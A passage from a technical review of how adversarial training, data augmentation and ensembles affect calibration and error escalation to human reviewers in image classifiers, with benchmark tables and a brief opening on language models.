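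These tests show only what particular attacks achieved, and a better attack might do more damage. *CalCErt* (2026) instead calculates an upper limit on how bad calibration can become within each confidence bin when someone alters a medical image. The method works with many existing classifiers. Such a limit would help an operator who relies on the confidence value itself, but it doesn't directly guarantee that right answers still receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

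### Unfamiliar images

Images that belong to none of a model's classes should also go to a human. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 unfamiliar ones and tested whether six robust models were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images. These came from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the CIFAR-10 classes in one test and were handwritten digits in another. The researchers then repeated both tests after manipulating the unfamiliar images to make the models more certain.

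AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Without manipulation, it was between 0.82 and 0.84 for the similar classes. With manipulation, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five models and from 0.840 to 0.348 for the sixth, which then usually gave unfamiliar images lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones.

The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images that would pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Model A is the one whose AUROC fell to 0.348, and B and C are two of the others.

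| Model | Similar classes | Similar classes, manipulated | Digits | Digits, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 21% | 27% |
| B | 51% | 69% | 53% | 57% |
| C | 60% | 76% | 82% | 89% |

Even without an attacker, more than half of the images from similar classes would never reach a human. Five of the six models also accepted more than half of the digits, although digits look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Ledda and colleagues point out that entropy measures doubt between the known classes, not whether an image is unfamiliar.

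They still regard the results as a sign of robustness, because in their earlier work even small changes could make a conventional model more certain about unfamiliar images than about any familiar one. The new test included no conventional models, so it doesn't measure how much adversarial training helped. Model A is also a clear exception, because it had the largest uncertainty span of the CIFAR-10 models, yet its robust accuracy of 64% was close to the middle of the group. An operator who chose it for its accuracy under attack would have had no warning that its confidence was so easy to manipulate.

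## Do more robust models escalate more of their errors?

More robust models usually don't escalate more of their errors on unaltered images, at least when the comparison is between different kinds of adversarial training. The models that resist attacks best tend to have confidence scores that are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on these images, so a smaller share of their errors reaches a person. Under attack, they let fewer errors through without human review in most tests, mainly because they make fewer errors. The size of that benefit depends heavily on which attack the researchers use.

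### One network, six training methods

Leaderboard models differ in more than their training method, so Sournac and colleagues trained every model themselves. They tested six existing training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four kinds of data augmentation and three random starting points each. They report results for all six methods on a large network, WRN-34-10, and for five on a smaller one, PreActResNet-18.

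Two of the methods are standard adversarial training and TRADES, which uses a consistency loss. AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP add adversarial weight perturbation to these, which shifts the network's parameters in a harmful direction during training so that the network learns to tolerate such shifts. IKL-AT (2024) also perturbs the weights and uses a modified consistency loss. TRADES-EMFF (2025) adds an estimate of how much evidence the network has for each class.

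The researchers tested each model on clean images, on attacked images, and on images with 15 types of ordinary damage at five severities. For the six existing methods, they measured confidence by the entropy of the model's probabilities, where lower entropy means higher confidence. The main attack was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks, including Square Attack and two versions of PGD, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

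### Better under attack, worse at ranking

The table shows results for the large network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, the lightest of the four kinds. AUGRC is the share of all cases that are wrong but accepted, averaged over all thresholds.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean AUROC | Clean AUGRC | AUGRC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.1% | 51.6% | 86.8% | 2.79% | 12.32% |
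| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 85.1% | 2.96% | 11.64% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 79.9% | 3.83% | 12.82% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 81.0% | 3.58% | 11.26% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 81.4% | 3.48% | 11.27% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 80.1% | 3.67% | 14.03% |

All six methods have nearly the same clean accuracy, so the differences in clean AUGRC come almost entirely from ranking. IKL-AT is 4.6 points more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training, but its clean AUROC is 5.4 points lower. Per 1,000 clean images, the average number of accepted errors rises from about 28 to 35. The drop in AUROC is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation between training runs was below one point for both methods.

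IKL-AT also ranks worse under AutoAttack, with an AUROC of 93.2% compared with 97.5%, but its AUGRC is better because the gain from higher accuracy is about twice the loss from worse ranking. The part of AUGRC that depends only on accuracy falls from 11.7% to 9.6%, while the part due to imperfect ranking rises from 0.6% to 1.7%.

In the figures Sournac and colleagues report for this augmentation, IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP have the lowest (best) AUGRC under attack of the six methods. This contradicts their description of the two methods as comparatively weak on that measure. The two methods are weaker at ranking predictions by confidence, but their higher accuracy more than makes up for it.

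The same figures also give the share of its errors that a model escalates to a person. Dividing AUGRC by the error rate gives the share the model accepts, averaged over all levels of coverage, and the rest are escalated. If confidence carried no information, the share escalated would be 50%.

| Images | Error rate, standard | Error rate, IKL-AT | Errors escalated, standard | Errors escalated, IKL-AT |
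|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.9% | 15.0% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| Ordinary damage | 23.9% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| AutoAttack | 48.4% | 43.8% | 74.5% | 74.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.6% | 40.6% | 65.1% | 66.4% |

On clean and damaged images, IKL-AT makes about as many errors as standard adversarial training but escalates fewer of them. Under attack, it makes fewer errors and escalates about the same share of them as standard adversarial training does.

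### How common are attacks?

Sournac and colleagues also average each method's results over clean and attacked images, and then over the four kinds of augmentation. On these averages, IKL-AT improves accuracy from 68.1% to 69.9% but worsens AUGRC from 7.85% to 8.00%. TRADES-AWP beats standard training on both, with 70.3% accuracy and an AUGRC of 7.68%. More robustness therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more accepted errors overall.

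However, TRADES-AWP scores better overall only because of the attacked images. On clean images its average AUGRC is 3.59%, compared with 3.17% for standard training. The combined measure weights clean and attacked images equally, but few services are under attack half the time. If the weights matched the actual mix, TRADES-AWP would score better only when attacks made up more than about 36% of the images. That figure is approximate because the calculation assumes separate thresholds for clean and attacked images. For a hospital that doesn't expect attacks, standard adversarial training would be the better choice of the two.

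### Is the consistency loss to blame?

With basic augmentation, the two methods that train on attacked images with their correct labels have clean AUROCs of 85% to 87%, while the four that use a consistency loss have 80% to 81%. The fairest comparison is between standard training and TRADES, which use the same learning rate and schedule. The two differ by about one point in both clean and robust accuracy, but by seven points in clean AUROC. IKL-AT is harder to interpret because it also uses weight perturbation, a higher learning rate and a different schedule.

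This pattern fits the earlier argument that a consistency loss can reinforce wrong answers as well as right ones, but the evidence is indirect because the benchmark doesn't track individual errors through training. The researchers' new method, EV-AT, also has a consistency loss, yet its clean AUROC is 85.7% using its own confidence score. The loss may therefore be harmful only in some forms.

### A harder task and a smaller network

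IKL-AT had higher robust accuracy and lower clean AUROC than standard training in all 16 comparisons, which covered every combination of two datasets, two networks and four kinds of augmentation. Whether its worse ranking on clean images leads to more accepted errors depends on how much accuracy the method gains.

On CIFAR-100, with the large network and basic augmentation, IKL-AT raised clean accuracy from 60.6% to 65.1%, while AUROC fell only from 82.8% to 80.7%. Clean AUGRC improved from 11.90% to 10.47%. Averaged over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT had the better AUGRC in all eight CIFAR-100 comparisons.

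On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, IKL-AT did worse in all four comparisons. With basic augmentation, its robust accuracy was 50.9%, up from 48.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 80.1% and clean AUROC from 83.6% to 76.4%. The average number of accepted errors per 1,000 clean images rose from 41 to 58. Even under AutoAttack, IKL-AT led to more accepted errors than standard training with every kind of augmentation, although the difference was negligible with the basic kind. These results most closely match the worry that a model can become more robust and still pass more errors to its users.

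The large network on CIFAR-10 falls in between. IKL-AT had better combined AUGRC with two kinds of augmentation and worse with the other two. A developer can't predict the outcome from the gain in robust accuracy alone.

### The human workload at 5% risk

An operator who wants at most 5% of the model's own answers to be wrong needs to know what share of cases the model can still handle, which is called its coverage. Sournac and colleagues measured coverage under AutoAttack for three of the existing methods, using the large network, CIFAR-10 and an augmentation method called AugMix. It was 0.26 for TRADES-AWP, 0.23 for IKL-AT and 0.18 for TRADES-EMFF. Combining these figures with each method's accuracy under attack gives the following approximate workload for 1,000 attacked images.

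| | TRADES-AWP | IKL-AT | TRADES-EMFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in total | 524 | 554 | 499 |
| Images the model answers itself | 260 | 230 | 180 |
| Accepted errors | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Images sent to people | 740 | 770 | 820 |
| Right answers sent to people | 277 | 335 | 328 |

IKL-AT gives the most correct answers but can answer fewer images without human review than TRADES-AWP. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered about 583 images within the same 5% limit. Instead, people review 770 images, including 335 that the model got right. The gap between IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP may be partly chance, since TRADES-AWP's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of three points across training runs.

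Confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones under attack. The AUROCs of these three methods under AutoAttack were between about 91% and 93%, so the researchers' conclusion that it no longer does is too strong. Coverage is low largely because the models get around half of the attacked images wrong. If a model accepted 500 out of 1,000 attacked images, the 5% limit would allow only 25 errors, so it would have to catch about 95% of its roughly 500 mistakes.

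These workloads also assume that the operator chose the threshold using attacked images. An operator who chose it using clean images would have to notice the attack, raise the threshold, and find people to review about three quarters of the images.

### The choice of attack changes the result

For every method in the benchmark, confidence seems to detect errors better under AutoAttack than on clean images. An attack is unlikely to make confidence more reliable, and a test with 100-step PGD suggests that the high AUROC for error detection has more to do with AutoAttack than with the models. The table shows results for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the large network and Cutout, an augmentation method that hides part of each image.

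| Images | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.4% | 85.8% | 3.09% |
| AutoAttack | 52.1% | 97.1% | 12.20% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 55.3% | 77.7% | 15.54% |

AutoAttack lowers the model's accuracy more than PGD does, but PGD does more damage to escalation because more errors get past the confidence threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, the model accepts about 155 errors per 1,000 images under PGD and 122 under AutoAttack.

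One likely reason is early stopping, as with the Squares results in the previous section. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", and images with a top probability below 0.80 go to a person. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes may leave "dog" at 0.51, so the image is escalated. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so it might push "dog" to 0.90, and the error would not be escalated.

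Stopping near the boundary between two classes probably isn't the whole explanation, because two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD. How an evaluation treats images that resist the attack may also matter. PGD alters every image, so it can lower the model's confidence even in answers that stay right. If an AutoAttack evaluation uses the original image whenever all four attacks fail, the model keeps its full confidence in those right answers, which makes them easy to tell from the errors. The benchmark's figures can't separate these two explanations.

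Attacks also tend to create errors from right answers that were already doubtful. When an attack barely changes those answers, the result is close to the case Ding and colleagues described, in which AUROC rises although the model has only got worse.

The comparison between training methods also changes with the attack. With basic augmentation, standard training has an AUROC 4.3 points higher than IKL-AT under AutoAttack. Under PGD, both have an AUROC of 77.7%, and IKL-AT has a clearly better AUGRC (13.64% compared with 15.92%). On the smaller network, with every kind of augmentation, IKL-AT let more errors through than standard training under AutoAttack but slightly fewer under PGD. Some of the differences under PGD are no larger than the variation between training runs, but IKL-AT no longer has the disadvantage it had under AutoAttack.

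PGD is the more relevant test for an operator worried about deliberate attacks, since an attacker has no reason to stop at an error that a person will catch. But PGD lowers the probability of the correct label without targeting the threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could instead try to raise the probability of one wrong label above it, so the accepted errors under PGD may understate what such an attacker could achieve.

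### Stronger augmentation did not help

AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each training image and is designed to improve both accuracy and confidence on damaged images. In the benchmark, however, every adversarial training method on CIFAR-10 with the large network had a worse combined AUGRC with AugMix than with basic augmentation.

| Method | Combined AUGRC, basic | Combined AUGRC, AugMix | AUGRC on damaged images, basic | AUGRC on damaged images, AugMix |
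|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.56% | 7.93% | 5.58% | 5.67% |
| AT-AWP | 7.30% | 8.41% | 6.00% | 6.93% |
| TRADES | 8.32% | 9.85% | 6.90% | 6.45% |
| TRADES-AWP | 7.42% | 8.45% | 6.49% | 6.27% |
| IKL-AT | 7.38% | 8.46% | 6.40% | 7.23% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 8.85% | 9.38% | 6.82% | 6.88% |

The existing methods showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and with the smaller network. The combined figure covers only clean and attacked images, which AugMix isn't mainly meant for, but the results on damaged images were not much better. Accuracy on damaged images rose for four of the six methods, while AUGRC improved only for TRADES and TRADES-AWP. For standard training and TRADES-EMFF, confidence became worse at picking out the remaining errors, which roughly cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

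The TRADES result with AugMix is unreliable because its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost eight points across runs, but the other methods show the same pattern. On clean images, both accuracy and AUROC fell for all six methods. One possible reason is that adversarial training is already difficult for a network and stronger augmentation makes it harder, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

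AutoAugment, which applies combinations of changes that an earlier search found useful, had more varied effects. On damaged images, it improved the AUGRC of TRADES-EMFF from 6.82% to 4.60% and that of TRADES from 6.90% to 5.26%, but worsened that of standard training from 5.58% to 6.19%. A developer who adds augmentation to a robust model therefore has to measure accepted errors again for that combination of training method and augmentation.

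### Compared with conventional training

The benchmark includes no conventionally trained model, so it can show that escalation works less well with some kinds of adversarial training than with others, but not whether adversarial training itself makes escalation worse. Standard adversarial training ranks clean images best among the existing methods, but it may still rank them worse than conventional training of the same network would.

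There are signs that robustness training weakens confidence scores. Galil and colleagues mention AUROCs of 92% to 94% for classifiers on CIFAR-10, while the existing methods in the benchmark had clean AUROCs of 74% to 87% on that dataset. This comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in design and confidence score, but the matched networks that Grabinski and colleagues tested differ in the same direction.

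To compare training methods more fairly on ImageNet, Galil and colleagues chose pairs from their 523 classifiers that had the same architecture and training, except that one model in each pair used the method being tested. They tested adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset, training with weak or partial labels, and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. Distillation improved AUROC and calibration the most, often even when the imitated model was worse on both measures. Adversarial training brought no comparable gain.

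That result is weak evidence about models built to withstand attacks. Some of the adversarially trained classifiers used AdvProp, which is mainly a way to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Others used ensemble adversarial training, in which the altered images come partly from attacks on other networks. The study also tested all models on unaltered images, so it could not detect any benefit under attack.

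It does show how much ranking depends on choices other than robustness. Within families of similar models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Among 31 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, more accurate models usually ranked their answers better (a correlation of 0.84). Among seven ResNeXt models, the more accurate ones almost always ranked their answers worse (−0.96).

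The choice of architecture can determine whether an operator can work within a strict error limit. One vision transformer answered 47% of ImageNet images with 99% accuracy. No model of any other type could answer more than 30% at that accuracy, even though some were just as accurate overall. But vision transformers trained with some recipes ranked their answers no better than other architectures did, and Galil and colleagues could not identify which part of the successful recipes made the difference. Pretraining on more images didn't explain it, and neither did heavier augmentation, since some of the best models had used very little.

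## What does data augmentation do to confidence?

The effect of data augmentation on confidence depends largely on how the method treats labels. Methods that alter a training image but keep its label tend to improve calibration on damaged images. Others blend two images and their labels, which lowers the model's confidence. This often improves calibration too, but in several experiments it made confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

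### Keeping the label or blending it

Crops, flips, rotations, added noise and the combinations in AutoAugment all change the image but keep its label, so the model learns to classify a tilted or noisy image of a cat as a cat.

Mixup blends instead. Training picks two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random, with hard labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and combines them in a random proportion $\lambda$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

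Suppose $\lambda = 0.7$, the first image is a cat and the second a dog. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The loss on this blend is lowest when the model gives exactly those probabilities, and a confidence of 0.99 in "cat" makes it much higher. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how even the blends are. When $\alpha$ is near zero, one image almost always dominates. When $\alpha = 1$, every proportion is equally likely, and the larger of the two label values averages 0.75.

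CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area, so a rectangle covering 30% of the picture gets 0.3 of the label. But the rectangle may contain only grass or sky. In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation model to outline the objects in ImageNet photographs. In 17% of the blended images, one of the two originals contributed no visible part of its object but still received a share of the label. For the smallest fifth of objects, this happened in 33% of blends. Training on such labels teaches a model to assign lower confidence to clear pictures.

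### AugMix on damaged images

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed a label-keeping method for robustness to ordinary damage. It makes three altered versions of an image, each by applying one to three random operations such as rotation. It averages the three versions with random weights $w_i$ and blends the result with the original in a random proportion $m$:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

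The blended images all come from one photograph, so the label stays the same. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but blending keeps the result close to the original.

Training makes two such images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and adds a consistency loss to the usual loss on the original:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\text{JS}\big(f(x),\,f(x_1),\,f(x_2)\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, unrelated to mixup's proportion. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far the three outputs lie from their average. If the model gives "dog" 0.95 on the original and 0.60 and 0.70 on the altered images, the average is 0.75 and the divergence is about 0.07. The divergence is zero when all three outputs are identical. Like the consistency loss in TRADES, this loss can in principle spread a wrong answer from one version of an image to the others.

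Hendrycks and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with each of several methods and tested them on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C. They excluded any AugMix or AutoAugment operation that resembled the damage in CIFAR-10-C. Their calibration measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. The table gives averages over the four networks.

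| Training | Error, clean | Error, damaged | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |

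AugMix more than halved both the error rate and the calibration error on damaged images, without worsening either on clean ones. Oddly, models trained with Mixup are better calibrated on damaged images than on clean ones. Underconfidence would explain this, as it did for the large pretrained models.

The study measured calibration but not ranking, yet the AUGRC formula makes it very likely that AugMix reduces accepted errors on this kind of damage. Even if AugMix confidence carried no information about which answers were wrong, a 12.5% error rate would put accepted errors, averaged over all thresholds, at about 6.3% of cases. A network with a 29% error rate would need an AUROC of about 0.90 to do as well. The conventional CIFAR-10 networks that Grabinski and colleagues tested only just reached or slightly exceeded that level on clean images, and damage usually makes ranking worse.

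The benefit may not extend to changes that occur naturally. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) found that AugMix did well on artificial damage but poorly on the WILDS datasets, which include tissue slides from new hospitals. AugMix also made escalation worse when Sournac and colleagues combined it with adversarial training.

### How much blending is too much?

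*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) tested mixup on several image and text datasets and found that it usually improved calibration as well as accuracy. The results depended heavily on the strength of the blending. These are the results for one network, ResNet-18.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
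| No mixup | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, mild ($\alpha$ = 0.4 or 0.5) | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, strong ($\alpha$ = 1) | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |

Strong blending made the model underconfident, so its calibration was much worse than with no blending. Accuracy hardly changed between the two settings, so a developer who tuned $\alpha$ for accuracy alone could easily choose the one with worse calibration. A strong setting may also be why mixup did so badly on clean images in the AugMix comparison.

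Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether mixup's calibration benefit came from the blended images or the blended labels. They blended the images but gave each blend the full label of its dominant image, and the benefit disappeared. They conclude that hard labels contribute to the overconfidence of ordinary networks. The effect of blended labels also lasted through long training, as the calibration error of the mixup models didn't gradually rise over 1,000 passes through the data.

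Training with hard labels can also produce good calibration. *InstructMixup* (2026) edits patches of an image so that its original hard label still fits, and reports an ECE of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, lower than the other mixing methods it was compared with. Hard labels seem to harm calibration less when they still describe the image than when 40% of the image shows something else.

Mixup may also help a model give lower confidence to images that belong to none of its classes. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested it on ImageNet photographs from other classes. With mixup, the chance that a familiar image received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one rose from 81% to 83%. When the unfamiliar images were random noise, it rose from 73% to 96%. These results come from one network trained on one dataset, and noise is a much easier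 case than a plausible photograph.

Mixup's calibration benefit is less useful to an operator because temperature scaling can also lower confidence and takes minutes. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) cites work in which models trained with mixup could end up worse calibrated after temperature scaling than models trained without mixup. A fair comparison would apply temperature scaling to both models first.

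### Why mixup and ensembles work badly together

Ensembles improve calibration, and mixup does too at mild settings. But Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* that combining the two makes calibration worse.

For example, suppose three models classify ten images as cat or dog. All three get the first image wrong, and each gets one other image wrong that the other two get right. Each model is right 80% of the time, and their averaged output is right 90% of the time. If every model always has confidence 0.70, the average confidence is also 0.70 when they agree, but it falls to $(0.70 + 0.70 + 0.30)/3 = 0.57$ on the three images where one model disagrees. The table compares these underconfident models with three overconfident ones that give the same answers with confidence 0.95.

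| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One underconfident model | 80% | 0.70 | 0.10 too low |
| Ensemble of three | 90% | 0.66 | 0.24 too low |
| One overconfident model | 80% | 0.95 | 0.15 too high |
| Ensemble of three | 90% | 0.86 | 0.04 too low |

Averaging raises accuracy but cannot raise mean confidence above that of the members, so it corrects overconfidence but makes underconfidence worse. With a threshold of 0.80, the underconfident ensemble sends all ten images to a person, while the other sends three. But both ensembles rank the images in the same order by confidence, so a lower threshold for the underconfident one would remove the difference.

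Wen and colleagues measured the effect with a large network and several kinds of ensemble. Each deep ensemble had four separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble needs fewer computing resources because its four members share most of their parameters.

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 96.22% | 1.8% | 81.85% | 2.8% |
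| with mixup | 96.98% | 6.4% | 83.12% | 9.7% |
| with class-adjusted mixup | 96.94% | 1.2% | 83.02% | 2.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.66% | 0.8% | 82.70% | 2.1% |
| with mixup | 97.11% | 6.2% | 83.90% | 9.4% |
| with class-adjusted mixup | 96.95% | 1.9% | 83.68% | 5.2% |

On ImageNet, mixup barely raised the ECE of a BatchEnsemble, from 2.0% to 2.1%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the ECE from 12.9% to 9.3%, because the ensemble without mixup was overconfident on those images.

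The proposed remedy, CAMixup, turns mixup on or off for each class. After every pass through the training data, it compares each class's accuracy with its average confidence on held-out images. If confidence is at least as high as accuracy, training uses mixup for that class. Otherwise, it uses the class's images unblended. On CIFAR-10, CAMixup applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. It fixed the problem for BatchEnsemble but only partly for deep ensembles, which were still better calibrated without any mixup.

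CAMixup might also improve ranking, since it lowers confidence mainly in the classes where the model makes most of its mistakes, but Wen and colleagues didn't measure that.

They argue that methods that leave labels unchanged, such as AugMix, avoid the clash, but their results only partly support this. Adding AugMix to a deep ensemble lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.8% to 0.6% but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 2.1% to 5.1%.

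### Better calibration, worse ranking

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that methods that improve calibration mostly did not help to catch errors. On CIFAR-10, mixup improved ResNet-110's calibration, lowering its ECE from 4.1% to 3.0%, but also lowered its AUROC for error detection by almost four points. The table gives the AUROC for all four networks and includes label smoothing, which softens the label without changing the image.

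| Network, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| WideResNet | 93.2% | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| DenseNet | 92.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% |

Both methods lowered the model's confidence in its right answers, so the confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapped more. Because the model had been overconfident overall, this also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the excess confidence had been in the wrong answers.

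AUROC can also fall harmlessly, when training removes the errors that were easiest to spot. *OpenMix* (2023) reports both accuracy and AUROC for similar networks, which is enough to check whether a fall was harmless. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised one network's accuracy from 94.3% to 94.7% but lowered its AUROC from 90.1% to 86.2%. By the AUGRC formula, the average number of accepted errors per 1,000 images rose from about 6.9 to 8.3, so this fall in AUROC was harmful. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%, AUROC hardly changed, and accepted errors fell from about 65 to 60 per 1,000 images.

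Even on CIFAR-10, whether mixup helps depends on how many cases people can review. *OpenMix* also reports the share of errors that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of correct answers, which was 43.3% with ordinary training and 40.7% with mixup. At that threshold both models answer about 920 of 1,000 images, with about 25 errors under ordinary training and 22 under mixup. An operator who reviews only the least confident 8% of cases is therefore better off with mixup. Mixup is worse on average over all thresholds because it leaves more errors among the most confident answers, and those errors matter most to an operator who automates only the safest cases.

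CutMix has produced more encouraging results on a different task, labelling every pixel of a street scene as road, pavement, car and so on. Landgraf and Ulrich (2026), in *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, trained six models for this task and split the pixels of each image into a more certain half and a less certain half. In five of the six models, CutMix raised the share of wrong pixels that fell in the less certain half, in one case from 73% to 84%. ECE hardly changed, so ranking improved but calibration did not. The sixth model, the largest, got worse, which the researchers attribute to an unlucky choice of saved model. CutMix may not help a whole-image classifier in the same way, because labelling whole images is a different enough task from labelling pixels.

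### Label smoothing under a strict error limit

Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the label from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. Label smoothing is standard in ImageNet training because it tends to raise accuracy.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in the amount of label smoothing, $\alpha$. They left out mixup and CutMix because those also alter the labels. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the models answered nearly every case, but smoothed models soon made more errors than unsmoothed ones as they answered fewer cases. To keep errors to 1% of accepted ImageNet answers, every smoothed model had to send almost every image to a person.

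The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% with the highest confidence scores (9,088 images).

| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | Accepted errors, photographs | Accepted errors, sketches | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
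| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

The pattern was the same but weaker in a vision transformer, where accepted errors rose from 125 without smoothing to 548 at the strongest setting. Coverage was fixed, so a change of threshold cannot explain the increase.

The result is surprising at first, because softening every label by the same amount shouldn't change the order of the cases. That would be true if the model fitted all its data equally well. Xia and colleagues compared the training updates with and without smoothing. If the model's current answer has a probability $P_{\text{err}}$ of being wrong, smoothing adds a downward push on the largest raw score with strength

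$$\alpha(1-P_{\text{err}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

At equal confidence, smoothing lowers the model's confidence more when its answer is more likely to be right. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for an answer with a 5% chance of being wrong, but only 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. The measurements were consistent with this. At the same softmax confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top raw scores on its wrong answers than on its right ones, while the ordinary network showed little difference.

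*MaxSup* (2025) gives a related explanation. It splits the smoothing loss into two parts. One part shrinks the gap between the correct label's score and any lower score, which reduces overconfidence. The other applies only when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one, and it rewards the model for widening that gap.

These findings may also explain why some accurate models in the survey of 523 ImageNet classifiers had poor ranking. Xia and colleagues looked up how developers had trained the weak performers and found that many had used label smoothing.

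### Repairing the scores

Underconfidence costs reviewers' time until someone resets the threshold, whereas bad ranking lets errors through at any threshold. For label smoothing, though, the top raw score still holds some of the lost information, and Xia and colleagues recovered it with a method called logit normalisation. It replaces softmax confidence with

$$\frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}},$$

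where the $z_k$ are the raw scores, shifted to average zero, and developers choose $p$ on held-out data. Unlike temperature scaling, this lowers the score of answers whose top raw score is high for their softmax confidence, and in a smoothed model those are more often wrong. The method brought smoothed networks close to ordinary ones at every coverage. It did almost nothing for the ordinary networks, whose raw scores held no such extra information.

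It is unclear whether normalisation also repairs mixup models, because Xia and colleagues left mixup out of their experiments. Many ImageNet training recipes combine mixup with label smoothing, and some papers don't mention the smoothing because it is so common. An operator who downloads such a model may not know how its developers softened the labels, but can still run it on a few thousand labelled cases, with and without normalisation, and count the errors among the predictions it accepts.

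## Does adversarial or safety training make language models overconfident?

Training only on adversarially collected text can make a language model overconfident, especially on inputs that people disagree about. In the most detailed experiment, adversarial training on altered text hardly changed confidence, and some models were extremely confident because of a separate step in the training procedure. Preference training, which helps turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, probably raises confidence, but it isn't meant to improve robustness. Safety classifiers are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar attacks, but the studies compare finished products, so they can't show whether robustness training causes this.

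### Data written to fool a model

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Many cases are ambiguous. If a woman carries a guitar case into a bar, readers will disagree about whether it follows that she is a musician.

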